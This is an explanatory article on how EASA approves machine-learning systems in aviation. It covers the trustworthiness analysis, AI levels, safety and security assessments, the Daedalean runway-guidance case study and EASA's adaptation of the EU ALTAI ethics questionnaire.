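# EASA's AI trustworthiness analysis and its use of the EU ethics assessment list

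## What the trustworthiness analysis is and how it describes an AI application

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is the EU body responsible for civil aviation safety. It certifies aircraft and their equipment, approves the organisations that design them, and drafts rules for flight operations, air traffic management, pilot training and aerodromes. For some years it has also been working out how to approve systems that contain machine learning, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data. EASA wants the applicant, the organisation seeking approval for such a system, to begin with a trustworthiness analysis. In this analysis, the applicant describes the system and its intended use, assesses its safety and information security, and carries out an ethics-based assessment that EASA adapted from an EU questionnaire.

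The fullest account of the analysis is in EASA's Concept Paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, whose second issue dates from March 2024. The paper previews future rules and is not binding by itself. However, according to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), the agency was already applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. These are requirements EASA writes for a particular project where the general rules leave a gap.

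### Learned software and the four building blocks

Aviation authorities gain confidence in conventional software through development assurance, in which engineers write requirements for the system, break them down until they reach the code, and check the code against them. A learned model can't be traced to requirements in the same way. For example, EASA and the company Daedalean studied a system that finds the runway in a camera image. Engineers choose the network's architecture and the training images, but training sets the parameters that separate runway from grass, and nobody writes down a rule for telling them apart. The evidence therefore has to come largely from the data, the training and the tests. For EASA, the main difficulty is showing that a trained model will perform well enough on new operational data and remain robust in all foreseeable conditions.

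EASA's approach has four "building blocks", the first of which is the trustworthiness analysis. AI assurance covers the development of the model, the explanations that engineers and accident investigators need, and the recording of operational data. Human factors for AI covers what the system should explain to a pilot or controller, when it should do so, and how the person and the system should work together. EASA includes the last block, AI safety risk mitigation, because it accepts that an applicant may not always be able to open the "black box" far enough to meet every objective in the assurance and human factors blocks. The applicant then considers whether the remaining risk calls for an extra layer of protection.

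EASA describes the trustworthiness analysis as a gate to the other three blocks and requires it in its "full spectrum" for every application, while the depth of the others varies. EASA does not spell out the reason, but the depth of the other blocks depends on how much authority the system has and how serious a failure would be, and the applicant establishes both during the trustworthiness analysis. EASA treats the three assessments as work that continues alongside development until approval.

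In the Concept Paper, EASA sets numbered objectives for what the applicant should achieve. The prefix shows the subject: CO for the concept of operations, CL for classification, SA for safety, IS for information security and ET for ethics. Where it can, EASA adds an anticipated means of compliance (MOC), a provisional description of how an applicant could meet the objective. Under objective CO-05, for example, the applicant should document how it collects end users' input and takes account of it in development. The matching MOC is to involve representatives of those end users from planning through to certification. Some objectives, such as CO-01, have no MOC. EASA expects to complete the MOC using research projects, discussions with applicants and the industry standards now in preparation.

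### From end users to functions

The description of the application, which EASA calls its characterisation, takes seven objectives. The first three settle who and what the analysis is about.

Under CO-01, the applicant lists the end users, the people who will operate the system, with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise. The expertise includes any assumptions about training, so if a system is safe only when a specially trained crew operates it, the applicant has to state that condition from the start. The applicant also states the type of teaming between each end user and the system (none, cooperation or collaboration), which is used later in the classification.

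Under CO-02, the applicant states each end user's goals and the high-level tasks they perform in interaction with the system. In EASA's example of a descent, the goal is to manage the flight profile and the high-level task is to descend the aircraft. That task is divided into individual tasks. The AI-based system controls speed, using the throttle and airbrakes, while the pilot controls attitude and trim. A task can pass from one to the other over time, but only one of them has it at any moment. CO-02 does not go below the high-level task, which is the highest level at which human and system interact. The later classification starts from the same level.

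Under CO-03, the applicant sets the boundary of the system. The meaning of "system" differs between parts of aviation. For airborne equipment, it usually means a combination of inter-related items that performs a function. In air traffic management, EU law defines a functional system to include procedures and human resources as well as equipment, so controllers fall inside the boundary. Within the boundary, the applicant separates conventional subsystems from those that use AI. Each subsystem that uses AI has at least one AI/ML constituent, which is a bounded set of hardware and software that contains the model and its pre- and post-processing.

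Once the boundary is set, two pieces of work proceed in parallel. One is the concept of operations, or ConOps (CO-04), which describes how people will use the system. It starts from the end users and high-level tasks identified in CO-01 and CO-02, breaks the tasks down further, and specifies who does each one. Its core is a set of operational scenarios, each a sequence of actions in response to a triggering event in a given environment. EASA wants the scenarios to be written from the end user's perspective and to include degraded modes in which the system performs badly.

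The ConOps also contains the operational domain (OD), the conditions under which the whole system is meant to work, such as geography, weather and operating limits. Listing a range for each parameter is often not enough, because the acceptable range of one may depend on the value of another. For example, a vision system might work in haze by day but not at dusk. The applicant later refines the OD into a much more detailed operational design domain (ODD) for the AI/ML constituent. For a camera system, the OD might specify daylight approaches in a given visibility, and the ODD would also specify image brightness, distance and viewing angle.

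EASA acknowledges that pilots and engineers have always recorded operating conditions, but the record is now used differently. The ODD determines which data the applicant collects for training and testing, and later which inputs the system should treat as out of bounds. If the ConOps leaves out snow-covered runways, the training set will probably leave them out too, and testing on that data will not reveal the gap. The safety assessment also uses the limitations in the ConOps.

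Objective CO-05, on end users' input, applies throughout. The Concept Paper describes how the research team for Boeing's experimental auto-taxi system consulted a human performance expert and one representative of the flight crews who would use it, then turned their input into requirements the team could track and verify. That is a small sample, though perhaps a fair one for a research prototype, and CO-05 sets no minimum.

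The other piece of work is the functional analysis (CO-06), in which the applicant breaks the system's high-level functions into sub-functions, down to the lowest level, and assigns each to a subsystem, a constituent or a single item. This shows which items contain machine learning and which are conventional and can follow existing guidance. The breakdown supports the requirements for the AI/ML constituent and the functional hazard assessment, which examines what happens when each function fails. Boeing used System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which models a system as feedback loops between controllers. Its preliminary model has seven controllers, including air traffic control, the pilots, the supplier of the airport maps and the "autonomous executive" that plans the route and steers.

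### The AI levels

In the last step of the characterisation, CL-01, the applicant assigns the system an AI level and justifies the choice. The scheme starts from work by Parasuraman and colleagues (2000), who divided the functions that can be automated into four types: acquiring information, analysing it, making decisions and implementing actions. EASA combines these with the end user's authority, which it defines as the ability to make decisions without the other member's approval.

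| AI level | Function allocated to the system | Authority of the end user |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: human augmentation | Automation support to information acquisition or analysis | Full |
| 1B: human assistance | Automation support to decision-making | Full |
| 2A: human-AI cooperation | Directed decision and automatic action implementation | Full |
| 2B: human-AI collaboration | Supervised automatic decision and action implementation | Partial |
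| 3A: safeguarded advanced automation | Safeguarded automatic decision and action implementation | Limited, upon alerting |
| 3B: non-supervised advanced automation | Non-supervised automatic decision and action implementation | Not applicable |

A system is Level 1B rather than 1A if it helps the end user choose between courses of action. This applies even if it shows only some of the options, or if there are just two, such as accepting a suggestion or correcting it. A display that sorts traffic or predicts a trajectory is 1A.

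A system moves from 1B to 2A when it decides and acts automatically. For example, it might continue a landing at decision height while the pilot monitors everything and remains free to go around. EASA also classifies a system as 2A if it carries out a course of action after the human has made the decision, such as configuring the aircraft for an approach.

Levels 2A and 2B differ in their allocation pattern, which is who has which task at a given moment. The pattern is predefined in 2A, but in 2B it changes in real time, and the system takes over part of the authority to decide. The allocation scheme, which is the full set of tasks that the end user or the system may receive, is fixed at both levels. EASA adds that a 2B system should share "situation awareness" with the end user, but acknowledges that such a system has only a representation of the situation and that EASA uses the phrase for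 ease of reading.

At Level 2, the end user can intervene in the system's decisions and actions at any time. At Level 3A, they can intervene only when safety requires it, usually after an alert. EASA's example is an operator who supervises a fleet of drones and terminates the flight of one. At Level 3B, no end user takes part. EASA left the boundary between 3A and 3B provisional because Issue 2 has no objectives for Level 3. Issue 2 also excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and online learning, in which a model keeps changing in service. A model in scope stays frozen from the time of approval. The trustworthiness chapter does not distinguish between types of learning, however, so its objectives should still apply when the scope widens.

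If a system meets the criteria for more than one level, the applicant should choose the highest, based on the system's full capability. An applicant in doubt should also assume the higher level. However, EASA warns against classifying a system's low-level functions one by one. Many of them run without human monitoring, so this could produce a level that is too high and doesn't reflect the pilot's role. The classification excludes tasks that the human performs alone and tasks performed by subsystems without machine learning.

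The resulting AI level is static, unlike levels on ordinary automation scales, which can change during a flight, for example when a fault puts the aircraft into a more manual mode. The AI level is fixed because the applicant uses it during development to determine which objectives apply. A system that only gives advice in cruise but lands the aircraft by itself keeps the level of the landing function for the whole flight.

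### Three cases

In 2024 EASA found no compelling example of Level 2 outside research, so a task force of its Scientific Committee invented Proxima, a virtual co-pilot for large transport aeroplanes with a single human pilot. The main end user is the pilot-in-command, who has much the same role as in today's two-person crews, but with additional training and somewhat less authority over certain tasks. The air traffic controller is a secondary end user, who works as before but knows that they may be talking to an AI-based system over the radio.

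For CO-02, the task force sorted the high-level tasks under the headings fly, navigate, communicate and manage systems. Proxima can configure the aircraft, including lowering the landing gear, make entries in the flight management system, handle communication, and identify and manage failures. The controller's tasks are to communicate and to tell the pilot of any doubt about whether Proxima is working properly.

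The ConOps scenario is a flight from Paris to Frankfurt. During the approach, the automated flight control system fails, the autopilot disconnects, and the pilot decides to fly manually until landing. Proxima monitors the aircraft and the pilot. Depending on what it detects, it may start a conversation, operate aircraft systems or talk to the controller. The possible interfaces include speech, gesture, eye tracking, skin conductivity and brain signals, some of them used to gauge the pilot's workload and fatigue. This description supports a 2B classification because Proxima and the pilot have common goals and share tasks, Proxima has some authority to decide, the pilot can override it, and the division of tasks changes with events.

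Proxima is incomplete as a worked example. It has no functional analysis or defined OD, and the sentence stating its benefit (help with radio frequencies in poor audio) is carried over from another use case. A harder problem is that Proxima is supposed to detect when the pilot has become incapacitated, but the description doesn't explain what it does next beyond adapting its "level of support". If Proxima then flew on alone, nobody on board could override it, and the whole system would seem to belong at Level 3 under the highest-level rule.

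The other use case is the radio-frequency suggestion, a Level 1B tool that extracts a frequency from a controller's spoken instruction and proposes it to the pilot, who checks it before it takes effect. Boeing's auto-taxi system, at Level 2A, receives a taxi clearance by radio, plans the route and drives the aircraft along it while the crew monitors. The division of tasks does not change during the taxi.

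Neither classification is as clear-cut as it sounds. In one version of the radio tool, the frequency goes into the avionics automatically once the pilot accepts it. This looks much like the 2A case of a system that carries out a human decision, but EASA classifies both versions as 1B. In a note in the Concept Paper, EASA allows automatic action at Level 1 and treats it as irrelevant to the classification, which is hard to reconcile with the description of 2A.

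In the auto-taxi case, the system reads the clearance back to ground control without waiting for anyone's approval. The write-up acknowledges that this leaves the crew with only partial authority, which is characteristic of level 2B. It still argues for 2A, reasoning that a system belongs at the level it "most closely aligns with" and that one or a few higher-level features should not move it up. This conflicts with EASA's own rule that the highest level met applies. Level 2A is probably the sensible classification, since a readback is a minor action, but the rule would need an exception to allow it. Applicants near the boundary have good reason to prefer 2A because, for product certification, EASA expects levels 1A to 2A to fit the existing regulatory framework, whereas 2B will need new guidance and possibly changes to the certification specifications.

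### How the level selects the objectives

The objectives that an AI application must meet depend on its AI level and its assurance level. The safety assessment determines the assurance level, which is how rigorous EASA requires development to be, given how serious a failure would be. Assurance levels run from DAL A, the most demanding, to DAL D in aircraft certification, and from SWAL 1 to SWAL 4 in air traffic management. Chapter D of the Concept Paper combines the AI and assurance levels in one table of objectives.

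For each objective, EASA marks the AI levels to which it applies: all four from 1A to 2B, 1B and above, 2A and above, or 2B alone. It also marks how strictly the objective applies at each assurance level. The applicant should satisfy it with independence (in aviation practice, someone other than the developer does the checking), should satisfy it without that condition, or may decide whether to satisfy it. An objective for 2A and above therefore does not apply to the radio tool, however critical the tool may be. Objectives for all AI levels still apply to it, and the work they require depends on how serious a failure would be.

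EASA regards an application's AI level and its criticality as largely independent. A Level 1A system that only presents information can be safety-critical if a crew would act on a wrong value, and the stricter column of the table then applies. EASA also limits how critical the first approved applications may be, whatever their AI level.

The same table lists 21 objectives for the trustworthiness analysis. Some scaling applies even to these. In domains that grade information security measures by a security assurance level, a further table allows the applicant and the authority to negotiate whether the applicant needs to satisfy certain security objectives. "Full spectrum" is best read as meaning that no applicant may skip the characterisation or any of the three assessments, although how strictly the individual objectives apply can vary somewhat.

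### Changes since Issue 2

In November 2025 EASA published draft rules on AI trustworthiness as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The draft seems to leave the classification unchanged. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the draft addresses Level 1 and Level 2. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a post on the drone-regulation blog 120magl, lists the same four classes from 1A to 2B, with online learning still outside the scope.

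EASA has since added a Level 0 to the three broad levels in Issue 2. EASA (2026), in a September paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, defines it as AI that gathers and analyses information with no direct end-user interaction and no link to decision-making. mefby's essay *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) reports the same level in Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, released in June 2026, and distinguishes it from Level 1 solely by whether an end user deals with the system directly. Level 0 fills a gap in Issue 2, where every class up to 3A assumes an end user whom the system supports or who oversees it, because a program that sifts sensor data in the background has no such user. Proposed Issue 03 also covers subjects that Issue 2 had deferred, which EASA (2026), in announcing the consultation, lists as reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and the Level 3 applications in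 which the human is remote or absent.

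## How the safety and security assessments take account of machine learning

In aviation safety assessment, the worse the effect of a failure, the rarer the failure must be. For large aeroplanes, the usual target for a catastrophic failure is about one in a billion flight hours or less. Engineers estimate such probabilities from the failure rates of components, but they assign random failure rates only to hardware. Conventional software does not wear out; it fails because of mistakes in its requirements, design or code. Engineers therefore don't calculate a reliability figure for software. They control mistakes through rigorous development and design the system to limit the harm from any that remain.

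A trained model does not fit this division. It does not wear out either, but it will get some inputs wrong even if its developers followed every step correctly. If a network misses one runway in a thousand, there is no faulty line of code to repair. The misses affect the rest of the system much like random component failures, so the safety assessment needs an estimate of how often they occur.

EASA changes the existing assessment methods as little as possible. It notes that engineers already work with uncertain probabilities, since failure data for hardware is often imprecise and existing guidance tells them to make conservative allowances for this. Its test is that the risk to people, property and critical infrastructure should be no higher than with an equivalent traditional system. This test is easier to apply to landing guidance, which radio systems already provide, than to a virtual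 co-pilot, whose nearest equivalent is a person. EASA gives no method for choosing what to compare such a system with.

### Assurance levels and their limits

Under objective SA-01, the applicant performs a safety assessment of every AI-based system and subsystem and addresses any aspects specific to machine learning. The assessment starts, as usual, with the functional hazard assessment and the assurance level that follows from it. The applicant then carries the assurance level allocation down to the AI/ML constituent.

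EASA limits the assurance level of machine learning constituents. For supervised learning, in which the training data includes the correct answers, it will initially not accept constituents with any item at IDAL A or B, the two most demanding levels for aircraft, or at SWAL 1 or 2 in air traffic management. For unsupervised learning, in which the data has no such answers, it accepts only IDAL D or SWAL 4. EASA says it restricts the levels because operational experience is limited and some of the hardest objectives have no means of compliance yet at the highest levels.

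The applicant cannot use the architecture inside an AI/ML constituent to avoid the limit on its assurance level. In conventional design, engineers can sometimes lower the level of one item because an independent item backs it up. EASA does not allow this for items within an AI/ML constituent, although separate constituents in the same system may have different levels.

Some limit still seems to apply. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA describes the draft rules in NPA 2025-07 as "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems", without giving the levels. Research has gone further. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) develops safety arguments for a network that helps to align an aircraft with the runway centre line after touchdown. However, the system is hypothetical, and the team assumed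 level A to test its arguments more severely than an earlier level D case had. The US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored the work, but the report does not represent its policy, so it does not indicate that a regulator would approve such a system.

### Uncertainty and unfamiliar inputs

The applicant next lists the sources of uncertainty that affect the constituent and classifies each as epistemic or aleatory. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. For example, the training data may have missed part of the operational design domain (ODD), or the ODD itself may be incomplete. Adding suitable data reduces this uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as sensor noise, and collecting more data cannot remove all of it.

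EASA has the applicant address epistemic uncertainty through the learning assurance objectives, which belong to the second building block. In the safety assessment, the applicant reduces aleatory uncertainty as far as practicable and assesses its effect on the whole system. The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty is a little arbitrary. For example, EASA counts wrong labels as aleatory, although a team can correct many of them by checking the images again.

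The model's performance figures hold only inside the ODD, but a failed sensor or a change in conditions can produce inputs outside it. EASA expects the applicant to detect such inputs. If an input is outside the ODD, the constituent needs some other way to deliver the intended behaviour. If it is outside the operational domain of the whole system, the system can't perform its function, and alerts and procedures have to keep the operation safe.

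Inputs unlike the training data are fairly simple to detect when they consist of a few numbers, because software can check each number against a range. Range checks can miss an image of something absent from the training data, because each of the image's hundreds of thousands of pixel values may still be ordinary. For such cases EASA suggests an out-of-distribution detector, which scores how far an input differs from the training data.

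### From test error to failure probability

To include a model in a quantitative safety assessment, the applicant has to convert its measured errors into a probability of failure in operation. The applicant first defines how the constituent can fail, then chooses a metric that reflects the hazard. Accuracy across all images may be useful for comparing models, but it is a poor measure of danger if it counts small and large errors the same.

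The mathematics comes from statistical learning theory. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, set it out in a report that Daedalean prepared with the FAA. The in-sample error, $E_{in}$, is the average error on a finite dataset. The out-of-sample error, $E_{out}$, is the expected error over all the inputs the model could meet, weighted by how often each occurs. The difference between them is the generalisation gap. Nobody can measure $E_{out}$ directly, but under certain conditions theory provides a bound of the form

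$$P(E_{out} - E_{in} < \varepsilon) > 1 - \delta$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the margin allowed for the gap, and $\delta$ is the small probability that the dataset is so unrepresentative that the bound fails. The margin shrinks with more data.

Some invented numbers show how this leads to a failure probability. Suppose the model fails when it places the runway more than a set distance from its true position, and the metric is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The average error is then the share of images on which the model fails. If the model fails on 0.2% of test images and the margin is 0.1 percentage points, the applicant assumes a failure rate of up to 0.3% per image in operation. Suppose also that conventional software passes on wrong guidance only after three failures in a row. If failures are independent, the probability that the model fails on any three successive images is 0.003 cubed,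 or about 3 in 100 million.

If the margin is too wide to meet the safety requirement, EASA suggests constraining the training to obtain a tighter bound, or changing the system around the model. The applicant also studies where in the ODD the largest errors occur, and may restrict operations there.

That last step matters because $E_{out}$ is an average. In the invented example, suppose that all the failures occur in low sun, which accounts for 1% of images. The average is still 0.3%, but a pilot landing in low sun would face a failure rate of 30%. Even if those failures were independent, the probability of three in a row would be 2.7%. Independence is also doubtful, because successive images look alike and whatever makes the model fail on one will often make it fail on the next.

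EASA accepts part of this criticism. It notes that the errors are averages and tells the applicant to take that into account. In a footnote, it calls relating machine-learning probabilities to safety analyses "challenging" and says this needs further investigation. It also warns that two redundant networks protect against each other's failures only if their errors are uncorrelated, so the applicant has to check this.

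### Daedalean's landing guidance system

The system that EASA and Daedalean studied shows how much of the method can be carried out with real data. A camera on the nose of a small aircraft films the approach in daylight and good visibility. One neural network finds the runway, and another estimates six features of its geometry in the image. Conventional software converts these into the aircraft's position relative to the runway, smooths the result and shows the pilot any deviation from the correct path. EASA classifies this advisory version as Level 1A.

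Balduzzi and colleagues compared it with a version that lands the aircraft autonomously, and allocated these assurance levels:

| Function | Advice to the pilot | Autonomous landing |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the runway | D | D |
| Provide landing guidance | C | A |
| Monitor the system | C | A |

Wrong guidance without a warning is a Major failure in the advisory version, because the pilot can see the runway and correct the approach. In the autonomous version it is Catastrophic, because the aircraft could fly into the ground. EASA's limits would therefore allow the advisory version but not the autonomous one, though both use the same networks.

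In its own account, EASA rates the advisory system's possible failures more severely, at up to Hazardous, the category between Major and Catastrophic. It does not explain why its rating differs. On a large aeroplane, a Hazardous failure ordinarily calls for level B, which EASA does not yet accept. The rules for small aircraft can be more lenient, so the system might still qualify, but much depends on a severity judgement made before anyone has tested the model.

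When Balduzzi and colleagues divided the range of aircraft positions into 1,000 cells, only about 700 contained training or validation images. Most of the empty cells represented positions that are dangerous to fly in, such as a steep approach far to one side. The dataset also needed more images of bad weather, desert surroundings and runways wider than 50 metres.

For the generalisation gap, there were two kinds of bound to choose from. One uses the complexity of the model and tends to be very loose for neural networks. In an example that Balduzzi and colleagues cite from image recognition, the bound guaranteed an accuracy of just over 5% for a model that scored 65%. They therefore used the other kind, which relies on a large amount of test data:

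$$\varepsilon = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma\,\mathrm{erf}^{-1}(1-\delta)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

In this formula, $n$ is the number of test images, $\sigma$ is the spread of the errors, and $\mathrm{erf}^{-1}$ is a standard function that converts the required confidence into a distance on the bell curve. One of the six features is the horizontal position of the point where the runway's edges would meet. Its average error was 0.284, in units of the network's estimate of its uncertainty. With a million test images, the bound implies that the average error in operation is between 0.255 and 0.313. There is less than a one in ten million chance that any of the six features' intervals is wrong.

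However, Daedalean did not have a million test images. Balduzzi and colleagues assumed, "optimistically", that a set of that size would give the same results as their smaller validation set. They estimated that collecting it would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, and that 20 annotators would then need about six weeks to label it. With 10,000 images and the same assumptions, the margin would grow from 0.03 to 0.29, which is larger than the average error. They also left out one runway because the errors on it were biased, probably for lack of training data. The guarantee therefore does not cover a case in which the network did poorly, and an applicant seeking approval could hardly leave out a runway in this way without restricting the system to the others.

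Even a tight bound on the average error would not be enough, because the danger comes from rare large errors. Balduzzi and colleagues modelled the errors as a bell curve, which fitted well except at the extremes. They then simulated two approaches, 20 times each, to show how the errors would affect the aircraft's estimated position. A full assessment would need a very large number of approaches, and the study does not give a probability of dangerously wrong guidance.

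Balduzzi and colleagues give a probability for losing track of the runway. If the first network misses the runway on 10% of images and the software stops tracking after five misses in a row, the chance of an interruption in five minutes is about 1.6%. If it waits for ten misses, the chance falls to about 1.6 in 10 million. This improvement depends on the misses being independent. For the second network, the errors stayed correlated for about three seconds. At six images a second, ten misses take less than two seconds, so a brief patch of glare could cause all of them. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that a complete analysis would have to include correlation.

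Daedalean also trained several versions of the second network to estimate uncertainty. Each estimates the noise in the image, and disagreement between them indicates epistemic uncertainty. The system is designed to turn the guidance off when uncertainty is high or an image looks unfamiliar. In tests, the combined estimate of uncertainty was too high, which is safer than too low, but Balduzzi and colleagues thought it might mean the models were unstable.

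The flight tests took place in Florida in March 2021. On the first flight, the system temporarily lost the runway on two approaches. On the second flight, it gave slightly inaccurate guidance because the runway database contained wrong data, an error that could also affect conventional software. Daedalean had not yet built the monitoring that would have warned the pilot in either case.

### Checking the assumptions in service

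Much of the initial estimate depends on assumptions about future inputs, so EASA asks the applicant to plan how to check those assumptions in service. Under SA-02, the applicant identifies the data to record in order to detect problems and gradual losses of safety margin, and to check whether the inputs still match the ODD. For example, if an airline starts flying to desert airports, the images may drift away from those in the training set before anything goes wrong.

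Under SA-03, the applicant defines metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods in advance, which makes a later decline harder to explain away. EASA suggests updating the initial safety analysis with in-service data, so that measured failure probabilities gradually replace the estimates. For aircraft, it expects that applicants can use the existing system of certification maintenance requirements, but guidance for other domains is still to come.

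The landing system can check its output against GPS and, at some airports, a radio landing system. It can then record the cases where the difference is too large to be explained by the limited precision of those systems. Many applications have no such second source, so someone would have to establish the right answer afterwards.

### Security

EASA's certification specifications for large aircraft and rotorcraft already cover deliberate electronic interference that could affect safety. EASA applies AMC 20-42, the guidance for assessing such risks, to machine learning with some adaptation. Applicants in domains without such guidance can use AMC 20-42's principles for now.

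Under the three security objectives, the applicant identifies the risks to safety, including those to the datasets (IS-01), documents how it will reduce them (IS-02), and verifies that the protection works (IS-03). EASA draws its list of threats from a 2021 report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and describes three types of attack. An evasion attack makes small changes to an input that cause a large error in the output. A poisoning attack alters data to change how the model behaves. In an oracle attack, the attacker sends the model carefully chosen inputs and studies the outputs, which can help them copy the model or plan an evasion attack.

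The assessment has to cover much more than the aircraft, because poisoning can happen years before the system flies. Daedalean stored its data on its own infrastructure with cryptographic checksums, which reveal any later change. Because training might require outside cloud computers, it planned to protect the integrity of the data and verify the finished model without relying on the training process. This verification could miss a poisoned model that behaves normally on ordinary test images. EASA therefore mentions STRIP, a technique for checking a model for poisoning before it enters service.

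EASA warns that no commonly recognised protection has proved effective in all cases. The initial protection of a machine-learning system may therefore degrade faster than that of standard aviation technology. EASA wants applicants to design for this, so that the system fails safely and securely under an unforeseen attack. The degradation is a problem for a model that is frozen at approval, because the model can't adapt as attackers learn. New protection would have to come from the surrounding system or from an approved update.

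### Why risk mitigation can't fill the gaps

The extra layer of protection in the AI safety risk mitigation block can make up for gaps in learning assurance or explainability, but not in the trustworthiness analysis. An applicant can't skip part of the safety or security assessment and add a safeguard instead.

EASA doesn't justify the rule, but there is a good reason for it. To design a safeguard, the applicant has to know what could go wrong and how serious it would be, which the safety assessment establishes. A monitor that compares the landing guidance with GPS may make up for a network that nobody can fully explain, but it can't make up for a failure to notice that wrong guidance would be catastrophic once an autopilot follows it. The rule still allows backup channels and other architectural measures that result from the safety assessment, and any risk mitigation is added to them.

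EASA considered that, for Daedalean's system, an applicant could fully cover all the objectives and needed no extra mitigation. Given the missing test images and correlated errors, this is best read as a judgement that the work is feasible.

### The risk assessment in NPA 2025-07

The draft rules of November 2025 would turn much of this guidance into formal specifications. EASA presents the rules as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), the proposal also includes acceptable means of compliance, which are the established form for material that the Concept Paper only previews.

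The regulatory affairs team at CAE, which trains pilots and builds flight simulators, told Halldale that an organisation would have to complete a comprehensive risk assessment before requesting authorisation to use AI in any aviation context. The assessment would cover both traditional failures and AI-specific hazards, and continue throughout the system's life. EASA adds that organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. These requirements closely match SA-02 and SA-03.

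The change may be modest for aircraft manufacturers, who already perform safety assessments, but it is probably larger for flight operations, maintenance, pilot training and aerodromes. In Issue 2, EASA acknowledged that some domains had no guidance on an initial safety assessment and planned to develop an AI-specific risk assessment for them through rulemaking. The NPA appears to carry out that plan. An airline or training school that buys an AI-based system could then have to assess hazards in a way that, until now, has mainly been the job of companies that design aircraft and air traffic systems.

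## How the EU ethics assessment list was rewritten for aviation

EASA could adapt methods that aviation engineers already used for safety and security. It had no comparable method for ethics, so it worked through a general EU questionnaire on AI question by question. It decided that objectives written for other purposes already covered most of the questions, and it wrote new ethics objectives for some of the others.

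### The guidelines and the questionnaire

In 2018 the European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI, with 52 members from universities, industry and politics. The group presented its ethics guidelines in April 2019. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. The group started from four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explainability) and developed seven requirements, which EASA calls "gears":

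1. Human agency and oversight
2. Technical robustness and safety
3. Privacy and data governance
4. Transparency
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
6. Societal and environmental well-being
7. Accountability

The group also wrote questions for checking each requirement, and more than 350 stakeholders took part in a pilot. The final version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), came out in July 2020. The European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020) presents it as a checklist for people who develop or deploy AI. Its use is voluntary, and organisations answer the questions about their own systems. A web version then shows a score for each requirement and a list of recommendations. According to the Insight Centre's *How to complete ALTAI*, the results are confidential, and the Expert Group's members don't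 guarantee that an assessed system meets the requirements.

A common complaint about the ALTAI is that its questions are too general. *ETAPAS and ALTAI*, a policy brief from an EU project on technology in public administration, draws on 26 papers and on feedback from other EU projects. The papers on education and health care criticised the lack of questions specific to those sectors. Project teams reported that the questionnaire took a lot of time and expertise, that it made most respondents defensive, and that respondents skipped many questions. The teams wanted external reviewers to check the answers. The brief compares the ALTAI with the project's own assessment tool, so it is not a neutral source, but other users also found faults.

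Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023), in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, pointed out that users can't see how much each answer contributes to the score. They also criticised the ALTAI for recommending a separate fundamental rights assessment beforehand when skipping it or doing badly on it has no significant effect on the ALTAI result. In *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0*, a team received lower scores on two requirements but no recommendations for improving them.

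Rajamäki, Gioulekas and colleagues (2023), in *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies*, applied the EU ethics assessment list to three pilot projects in health care for older people, and the participants found it reliable and easy to use. *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, which describes another test in health care, concludes that the list is very useful only alongside good practices such as tailoring the analysis to the sector. EASA has tailored the analysis to aviation and made the assessment part of an approval process, so applicants are no longer the only ones who see their answers.

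### How EASA sorted the questions

Under objective ET-01, the applicant performs an ethics-based assessment of any system that uses machine learning, whatever its AI level. EASA suggests that the applicant take into account the seven gears, EASA's own clarifications, and the more specific objectives ET-02 to ET-08. EASA also expects the organisation to set up an AI ethics review board and to keep the assessment going.

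Annex 5 of the Concept Paper reproduces the ALTAI with EASA's changes and gives EASA's response beside each question. It has 77 lettered questions, many with sub-questions. G1.j, for example, is the tenth question under the first gear. The table counts the main questions by how EASA deals with them. If EASA cites an ethics objective along with others, the table counts the question under "ethics objective".

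| Gear | Questions | Other objectives or provisions | Ethics objective | Other authorities | Set aside | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agency and oversight | 11 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2. Robustness and safety | 21 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Privacy and data | 8 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4. Transparency | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Diversity and fairness | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
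| 6. Society and environment | 9 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 7. Accountability | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 77 | 50 | 14 | 4 | 6 | 3 |

For nearly two-thirds of the questions, the applicant needs no separate ethical analysis. EASA considers that the security verification under IS-03 covers the question of whether the developer has attacked its own system to look for weaknesses (G2.e). The data-recording objectives cover the question of whether someone can trace which data the system used for a decision (G4.c). This saves duplicate work and links the answers to evidence. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* takes a similar approach for medicine, matching each ALTAI requirement with evidence such as records of penetration tests. Applicants do need to check EASA's cross-references. For the question on involving end users (G5.i), the annex cites CO-06,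 the functional analysis, instead of CO-05, the objective on end users' input.

EASA also reworded many questions. The original G1.j covered a "stop button" or a procedure to abort an operation safely. EASA changed this to a procedure for the end user to safely override the operation, because a stop button is a particular design choice that doesn't suit every system. The change suits aircraft, which can't simply stop in the air. EASA also deleted a sub-question on whether users know the benefits of the system, since it has no bearing on safety risk.

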